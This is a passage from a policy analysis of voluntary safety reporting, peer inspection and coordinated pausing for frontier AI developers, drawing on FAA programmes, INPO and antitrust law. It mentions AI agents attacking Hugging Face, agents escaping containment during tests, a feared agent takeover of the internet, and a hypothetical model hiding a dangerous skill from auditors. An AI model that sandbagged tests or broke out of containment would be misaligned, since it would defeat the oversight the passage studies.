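Companies in this programme report to the regulator under their own names. According to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, the original version required a company to report a violation as soon as it found it, and before the FAA had learned of it another way. The violation had to be inadvertent and could not call the company's qualifications into question. The company also had to act immediately to correct the problem, then produce an FAA-approved plan for a lasting fix, including checks on its own compliance.

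A company that met these conditions received a letter of correction instead of a fine. Under the FAA's *AC 00-58A*, a 2006 version of the rules, the case stayed closed unless the company failed to finish the repair. The current version, *AC 00-58C* (2024), still calls for a "comprehensive fix" that the company proposes and the FAA accepts. The FAA reviews repeated violations case by case and may take enforcement action, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). AIN also reported that in October 2015 the FAA stopped automatically copying disclosures into its enforcement database.

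The company therefore receives leniency but not secrecy, and it keeps the leniency only if it repairs the problem. This arrangement would suit an AI developer whose safeguards had failed, because an outside body would need to know which company was involved before it could judge the repair. It would also avoid rewarding a developer that reported a failure and then carried on as before.

In the cases of July 2026, Anthropic would easily have met the requirement to come forward first. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have met it, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack without knowing who was responsible. An AI version of the programme would have to specify whether a developer loses the chance to claim protection once the authorities know about the incident, or only once they also know who caused it.

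Companies also cannot use the programme for defects that they already have a legal duty to report, according to the FAA. If AI law followed the same principle, every new reporting duty would leave fewer reports for a voluntary programme to reward. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes a separate programme for companies that design and build aircraft, but leniency from the FAA does not stop passengers from suing.

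Like ASRS, the company programme is based on circulars that are not law, but a court may still take them seriously. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) described a case where a federal appeals court sided with an individual who had claimed protection under the company circular. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer deciding whether to reveal a serious danger would probably want a firmer promise in advance.

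### Pilots and AI developers

The FAA can offer to let pilots keep their licences in exchange for a report. No US regulator licenses frontier developers, so none can make them the same offer. A regulator could still waive fines, but the leniency that persuades a pilot to spend half an hour on a form could be far too small to persuade a developer to report a dangerous system.

Pilots also know that somebody else may have seen the mistake. Justin Philip Flores pointed out in a comment on Accascina's article that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report. An AI developer testing a model inside its own network has much less reason to expect that anyone else will discover a problem. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents. Accascina agreed about visibility but replied that a shared system would at least provide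 a common record, which does not exist now.

Stronger outside monitoring would therefore make voluntary reporting more attractive, because a developer that expected to be found out would gain more by coming forward. This may be the most useful lesson ASRS offers AI policy. It also means that copying the immunity would not be enough without monitoring comparable to aviation's radar.

An AI developer who files a report might also give away trade secrets, unlike a pilot who reports a confusing chart. Wei and Heim expect competition to discourage voluntary reports in AI. They also point out that airline unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and that AI has almost no unions. In one of these programmes, a committee from the FAA, the employer and the union decides together whether to accept an employee's report, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Without a union,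 an AI company's staff would have nobody to represent them on such a committee.

The condition that a violation be inadvertent may be the hardest to apply to AI. A company that trains a more capable model, finds that it is dangerous and keeps going has acted deliberately, unlike a pilot who mishears an instruction. Excluding all deliberate acts from the safe harbour could leave out the most important cases, but including them would let a developer take a known risk and report it afterwards to escape the penalty. One solution would be to protect the report of a danger but not the decision to continue after reporting it.

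### Who grounds aircraft

NASA can warn people about a dangerous aircraft, but the power to ground it belongs to regulators. NASA's *Program Outputs* states that ASRS has no operational authority and depends on the cooperation of others.

The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. Some US pilots then sent ASRS reports about the MAX, including complaints that its manuals were inadequate, but the aircraft kept flying. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day, European regulators followed on 12 March, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

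Confidential reporting had not been enough to stop the aircraft, and the FAA was slower to act than its foreign counterparts. Boeing employees also did part of the safety certification on the FAA's behalf. Close cooperation with industry helps voluntary reporting, but it can make a regulator less willing to confront a company. Wei and Heim see the same risk for AI. This risk is a good reason to keep the body that receives confidential reports separate from the one that can order a halt.

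The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the FAA set new pilot training requirements. Other regulators decided for themselves when the aircraft was safe, with Europe waiting until January 2021 and China not approving the changes until December of that year.

A later grounding was much shorter. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, causing eight minor injuries. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and let them return after inspections, starting about three weeks later. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

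In both cases the order applied to every US airline flying the affected aircraft, and regulators set conditions for lifting it. OpenAI's training pause in 2026 applied only to OpenAI, which decided when work could resume. An AI regulator with the FAA's powers could order a pause and set the conditions for ending it, but an order to stop one model would still let rival developers continue with theirs, just as airlines kept flying Airbus aircraft in 2019. If several companies' models had the same dangerous ability, the order would have to cover all of them.

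Even in aviation, no international body could have ordered the MAX grounded worldwide, because ICAO sets standards but cannot ground aircraft. National and European regulators stopped the flights one after another, and each could close its own airspace without waiting for the FAA. A government can likewise keep a foreign AI model off its market, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from training one.

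## INPO and WANO: confidential oversight among nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body through which American nuclear operators confidentially inspect one another's plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work internationally. Both deal with companies, so they are closer to what a frontier developer would need than ASRS, which deals with individual pilots. INPO can also put pressure on a company that ignores its advice.

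### Why operators began inspecting one another

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the whole industry suffered. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that utilities cancelled 100 plants afterwards and that no new licence was issued for 32 years, although rising costs had already started to discourage utilities from building plants.

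Until then, American utilities had mostly taken little interest in reactors other than their own. INPO board members later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the industry had confused safety with obeying regulations. A presidential commission recommended that the industry also set and police its own standards, and the operators founded INPO in December 1979.

The title of Rees's standard history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, sums up the operators' motive well. They also had a direct financial stake, because under the Price-Anderson Act the other reactor owners have to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's liability insurance covers. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective than* that this made the owners one another's insurers.

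The 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed that an accident could also damage the nuclear industry in other countries. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989. According to INPO's *Our History*, they set aside competitive and regional differences because they saw nuclear safety as a common interest. Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members are governments, WANO is made up of operators.

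### From the inspection to the chief executives' meeting

The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes how INPO worked at the time.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president. On site they examined the equipment and how people worked, and watched control room crews in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want staff to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

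Each plant then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. INPO removed the plant's name before passing useful lessons to other operators, but once a year, at a closed meeting, its president read out every site's grade to the chief executives of all 26 operating companies. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and others might offer to lend staff. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

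INPO's confidentiality differs in kind from NASA's. INPO keeps a plant's problems from the public but reveals them to the people whose opinion the plant's chief executive probably values most. It also makes an exception for the regulator. INPO discussed general trends with the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

Insurance also gives plant owners a reason to stay in INPO and earn high ratings. Owners insure against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that they own. NEIL could look at INPO's ratings at least once a year, and it charged lower premiums to plants with top ratings. An owner that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried. The NRC requires plants to carry property insurance, so a plant that lost its coverage could have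 to close.

The oil spill commission gave INPO part of the credit for safety improvements since the 1980s, including fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC was also regulating the plants throughout. *Changing Business as Usual* also notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists had criticised some INPO inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

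### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. The case also shows how long a company can ignore private warnings.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). In December 1984, INPO inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's two top executives. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met both executives privately, and sent a small team to check on progress. After the next inspection, in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4.

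An NRC inspector saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, according to the agency's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). By June 1986 the NRC had fined the company three times and proposed a fourth fine.

Neither body seems to have realised how bad things were. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the control room crews more professional. The engineers told the company's managers about the operators' misconduct and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that operators were sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down.

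*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting that order. Neither Pate's letter nor Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) supports this, and Stello traces the order to the information received that month. The chapter also states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after its first 5. The insurer, NEIL, did not force a shutdown either, although Philadelphia Electric had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation.

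INPO had more influence once the plant was shut down. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without changing how the company ran its reactors. The NRC sent the plan back that October. Meanwhile, INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 and had to argue with the company for permission to read its internal investigation. When an INPO manager saw the files in December, they included an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once.

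In a January 1988 letter, Pate told the board that moving the same managers into new positions would not be enough. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners. The chairman and the president retired in March, and the company produced a revised plan that adopted some of INPO's recommendations.

The NRC accepted that plan in October 1988 and lifted its order in April 1989, more than four years after INPO's first warning. The reactors restarted in May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

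The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The fine was at most 0.5% of the total, so the threat of closure must have been a much stronger incentive.

INPO had correctly identified the problem years earlier, and its criticism carried weight with the board because it came from other operators. But the reactors stopped only when a regulator with the power to shut them down acted on a report from control room staff.

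### Critical Mass and the secrecy of INPO's reports

Pate marked his letter "private and confidential", but the NRC's copy is now public and carries the reference number of a freedom of information request. Any private safety body that shares documents with a US agency risks the same disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, and an agency can withhold them only under one of the Act's exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

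INPO had shared some of its safety reports with the NRC since 1982, Edwards wrote in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, an appeal ruling that the court later withdrew. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group set up by Public Citizen, asked the NRC for copies. The NRC refused, and the group sued.

Under a 1974 test, the NRC had to show that releasing the reports would either make it harder for the government to obtain such information or cause substantial competitive harm. This was difficult, partly because the NRC could have compelled operators to hand over the information anyway.

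The full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in August 1992. It kept the old test for information that companies must provide, but created one that agencies could meet more easily for information companies volunteer, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). An agency could withhold a voluntary report if the company would not normally make it public. The four dissenters objected that the new rule ignored what the information was about and undermined disclosure, the Act's main purpose, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

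The ruling encouraged voluntary reporting, but under it a company could lose protection if a new law made the same report compulsory. The Supreme Court abandoned the 1974 test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 case about food stamp sales. Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority that "confidential" means private or secret, and saw no reason to read the word differently for compulsory reports. Information qualifies as confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

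The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government must promise confidentiality for Exemption 4 to apply. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* advises agencies to consider whether they made such a promise, even by implication. An AI developer would be wise to get the promise in writing before giving a US agency a report on a dangerous model.

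The developer would also need to show that the report was commercial. The courts accepted this for INPO, a nonprofit, because disclosure could affect its members' business. But the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 cites a 2023 appeals court ruling that commercial consequences are not enough if the information is not commercial in itself. Test results for a product might well qualify, but it is less certain that a warning about a danger to the public would. Exemption 4 is also not a legal privilege, so someone suing the developer could still ask a court to order it to produce the report.

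### WANO after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident confirmed the operators' fear that one operator's failure would harm the others. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was offline, and Germany had permanently closed eight of its own.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, belonged to WANO and had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records. WANO gave its reports to the operator in confidence, so the public could not tell what reviewers had found at TEPCO's plants or whether the company had acted on it. WANO could put pressure on a member, but it could not fine one or close a plant. Its reviews also focused more on how staff ran a plant than on its design, so they were unlikely to question whether the sea wall was high enough.

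In October 2011, WANO's members agreed to review each plant at least every four years instead of every six, and to cover emergency planning, severe accidents and some aspects of design. WANO also began to supervise its regional centres more closely. These reforms did much more to broaden the reviews than to reduce secrecy or add sanctions. WANO still keeps its detailed reports confidential and must leave closures to national regulators.

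### Could AI developers copy the model?

Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, asked why INPO works and why other industries can't replicate it. Ellis had run INPO, so this pessimism about replicating it should be taken seriously.

AI developers share the operators' main motive, because a serious accident at one could bring restrictions on all. The lawsuit of November 2026 already targeted five of them together. Their chief executives are also few enough to meet in one room. The developers could afford good inspectors, which governments often cannot. INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and matched industry salaries.

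AI developers lack a regulator like the NRC, at least in the United States. Philadelphia Electric could not reopen Peach Bottom until it had satisfied the NRC, so it had a reason to listen to INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* warns against self-policing without that backing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". An AI version of INPO with no regulator behind it could fail in the same way.

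Insurance would not easily fill the gap. Frontier developers do not need it to train a model, and insurers have few past AI accidents on which to base a premium.

Competition is the other big difference. In the 1980s most American utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices. Closing Peach Bottom was expensive for its owner, but other utilities could not take its customers, and operators lost little by lending one another engineers. INPO has survived some states opening electricity generation to competition, so a monopoly may not be essential. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, while AI developers compete to have the best model. An inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn how Anthropic trains its models. Permanent inspectors who agreed not to join a developer for some years after leaving would be safer, though their knowledge would go out of date quickly.

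INPO also grades plants that use a few well-understood designs. AI developers have no comparable agreement on what a safe model is. They might find it easier to start by grading one another on practical matters such as how well they contain agents during tests, which was the weakness in the Hugging Face case.

Newcomers might refuse to join. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several nuclear startups were balking at membership in April 2026 (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). One reactor developer, TerraPower, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). A company with no reactors running has less to lose from another operator's accident, and a new AI developer trying to catch up might reason the same way.

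The oil spill commission expected oil companies to want assurances that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers would need those assurances even more if they wanted to pause together. INPO's members share inspectors and grades, but they do not agree among themselves to stop producing electricity.

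## Coordinated pausing and the antitrust obstacle

A coordinated pause may be illegal in the United States because antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

Felstead considers *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, the most developed plan for a pause. The paper links the pause to a specific finding about a specific model. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter instead asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer stopped.

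The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside assessor tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
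5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

During a pause, developers would stop training, postpone releases, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research so that nobody else could copy the capability. They cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett want participants to keep their frontier models on their own servers.

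The scheme does not define how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which other models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare but also want the tests to catch every model that could do severe harm. They suggest that ending a pause should require a model to pass harder and more varied tests than those that triggered it.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has control:

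| Version | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreed | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Common auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
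| Legally required | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because money or prestige could easily outweigh public pressure. They doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement with one another, and a developer that signed could still break it and pay the penalty. They consider the common auditor close to the best compromise between what would be effective and what developers might accept.

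### A pause run by a common auditor

Suppose developers A, B and C have each signed a contract with the same auditor. A is training a model called Kestrel. Under the contracts, a model fails if it breaks into more than two of ten well-defended test networks without human help. The auditor tests Kestrel, which breaks into four.

That result triggers the pause. A stops training Kestrel, cancels the planned release and limits access to an older model with a similar design. A also moves Kestrel to computers with no outside connection. The auditor then notifies B and C, as all three contracts allow. B is halfway through training a model much like Kestrel, so it has to stop. C is training a far smaller model and can continue if the auditor agrees that it is not similar to Kestrel.

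A and the auditor spend the following weeks working out how Kestrel gained the skill. A retrains the model and restricts who may use it. The auditor then runs a harder test with 20 networks, and Kestrel breaks into none of them. Before lifting the pause, the auditor must also rule out that Kestrel still has the skill but has learned not to show it. B has probably been asking to restart for some time, since its model never failed a test, but it has promised to wait for the auditor's permission.

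This version does not depend on A's willingness to report a danger, because the auditor finds it. The companies also commit before anyone knows whose model will fail. But confidentiality is weaker, because even if the auditor withholds A's name, B knows that the model belongs to A or C.

The auditor would have a lot of power. Alaga and Schuett estimate that a pause could cost developers millions or even billions of dollars, and expect them to accept that risk only if they trust the tests and if their main competitors also join. They consider letting each developer choose its own auditor, but warn that lagging companies might then try to trigger a pause to catch up. A pause may also come too late if the model is dangerous enough to cause harm during testing.

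### The case for slowing down

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic revived the idea in June 2026 with an essay by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm. They warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Rare faults in today's models could then become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

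Felstead reports that Clark and Favaro expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They did not offer to stop alone, which they thought "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Taken at face value, this is an assurance problem, in which each developer is willing to pause if it can be confident that the others will too.

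The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed in July. Its signatories included people with the authority to act on it, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to pause later.

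By September, Amodei wanted developers to start slowing down. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing down, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system might behave. He now thinks that even one or two extra years of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is stronger than a general appeal for caution because he explains what developers would do with the time.

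Amodei calls his proposal pacing and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, would check that they had. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei prefers regulation because it would also bind unwilling companies. But he wants developers to begin voluntarily because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

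### Objections to a slowdown

Many opponents of a slowdown fear that it would give China the lead. Amodei partly agrees. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If that estimate is right, American developers could lose a few months and stay ahead. They could take the one or two years Amodei hopes for and still keep their lead only if Chinese developers also slowed down or the gap widened. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which could widen the gap. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and wants him to say whether he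 would support a pause that included everyone.

Other critics doubt the danger itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) uses the group's own research to dispute the idea that self-improving software would become an all-powerful autonomous system. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that developers already have good reason to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, as it did in the Hugging Face breach.

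The harshest criticism concerns motives. According to Clubic, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules.

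These critics could be right about who would benefit even if the danger is real. Their objection applies less to Alaga and Schuett's scheme than to a general speed limit, because the most capable models are the most likely to fail a test for dangerous capabilities. A pause would therefore usually stop the leading companies first and might let smaller ones catch up.

### The commitments of November 2026

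On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

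As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This directly addresses recursive self-improvement by briefly stopping a new model from helping to build its successor.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals had not promised to wait. The estimate supports Clark and Favaro's argument that a company can do little by slowing down alone.

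On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers across the field agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

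Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work together. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Both companies wanted to slow down, but they had not agreed on what would trigger a limit, the question Alaga and Schuett had left open three years earlier.

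### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic's November delay and OpenAI's pause that summer don't raise much of a problem under section 1 because each company decided alone, but talks about a shared limit could.

A court reviewing an agreement between competitors must decide how closely to examine it. In most cases it applies the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, are usually illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without considering why the companies made them.

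A pause resembles a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se. It made an exception for the NCAA, which organises college sport, and applied the rule of reason because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA still lost. AI developers would find it harder to claim this exception, because they can build models without one another's help.

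Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

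Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Successful plaintiffs can collect treble damages (three times their loss), so if a joint pause cost business customers $500 million, the developers could owe them $1.5 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government decides.

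Other specialists are more optimistic. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend a pause as an ancillary restraint, a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

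### Why a credible pause is riskier

The features that make a pause believable also make it easier to challenge in court. In the Kestrel example, B has to stop because A's model failed. A plaintiff could use the three contracts to prove that an agreement exists, the test thresholds to establish its terms, and the auditor's reports to show that the companies carried it out.

Alaga and Schuett expected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but stressed that they were not experts in antitrust law. Felstead, an antitrust expert, considers the arrangement easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test reduces another's output.

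The contracts could drop B's obligation to stop and let the auditor only warn B about Kestrel. B would then make its own decision, which would greatly reduce the legal risk, but A would again have no assurance that B would stop. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down together from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

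### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks without breaking that law. Developers could reasonably argue that a warning about a dangerous model deserves the same treatment. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so.

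The 2014 statement gives much less support for a pause. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covers technical threats but does not settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. A safe harbour would therefore be on firmer legal ground offering confidential advice and reporting than arranging a joint halt.

Federal officials have sent mixed signals since the summer. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), in July the two agencies were updating their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Felstead wants the new version to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

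Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for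 a coordinated slowdown.

On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI. It gives developers a modest reason to report problems, because doing so can help show that their internal controls work, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). But the guidance concerns each company's own conduct and does not address whether competitors may pause together.

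Developers could get a more specific answer by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A, B and C could submit their contracts before signing them. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse to restrict competition.

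Customers and states could still sue the companies after a favourable letter, because it would reflect only the department's own intentions, although a court might find its reasoning persuasive. One of the Chamber's experts also questioned whether the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all after *Professional Engineers*.

### The Defense Production Act and new legislation

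The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Section 708 allows the president to work with companies on voluntary agreements that support national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private lawsuits. The government used section 708 in 2020 to help companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

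Before a pause could be approved, the president would have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general would then have to conclude that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A model that can break into critical networks might meet both tests. But governments have generally used these agreements to increase the supply of things like shipping or medical goods, and it is unclear how a court would view one that restricted production. The administration would also have to want a pause, and its officials have so far shown little enthusiasm for helping the largest developers coordinate.

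Congress could instead pass an exemption that permits developers to agree on a pause. Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted this. One feared that new technology would soon make such a law obsolete, and another expected Congress to handle it badly. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

A law requiring developers to pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Such a law is the fourth version of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November proposals move in this direction, since they would let regulators block the training of a model as well as its release.

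Such a law would not have to protect developers from other claims. According to thezvi, Amodei opposes using AI legislation to weaken existing liability and argues that companies that comply with the legislation should still be responsible for harm they cause through carelessness. A developer could pause without fear of an antitrust suit and still have to compensate anyone its model had already injured.

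### The European Union

American developers sell their models in Europe, so a pause would also have to comply with EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, about $1 billion, for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

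AI developers would argue that they were pausing to protect the public, whereas the carmakers had held back a technology that would have helped the public. Article 101 allows an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if they give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. A short pause after a failed test would fit those conditions better than an open-ended limit on progress. The developers would have to judge for themselves whether their pause qualified before stopping, and would have to prove that it did if the Commission disagreed.

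## Industry-run exchanges: the Frontier Model Forum and the SAFE proposal

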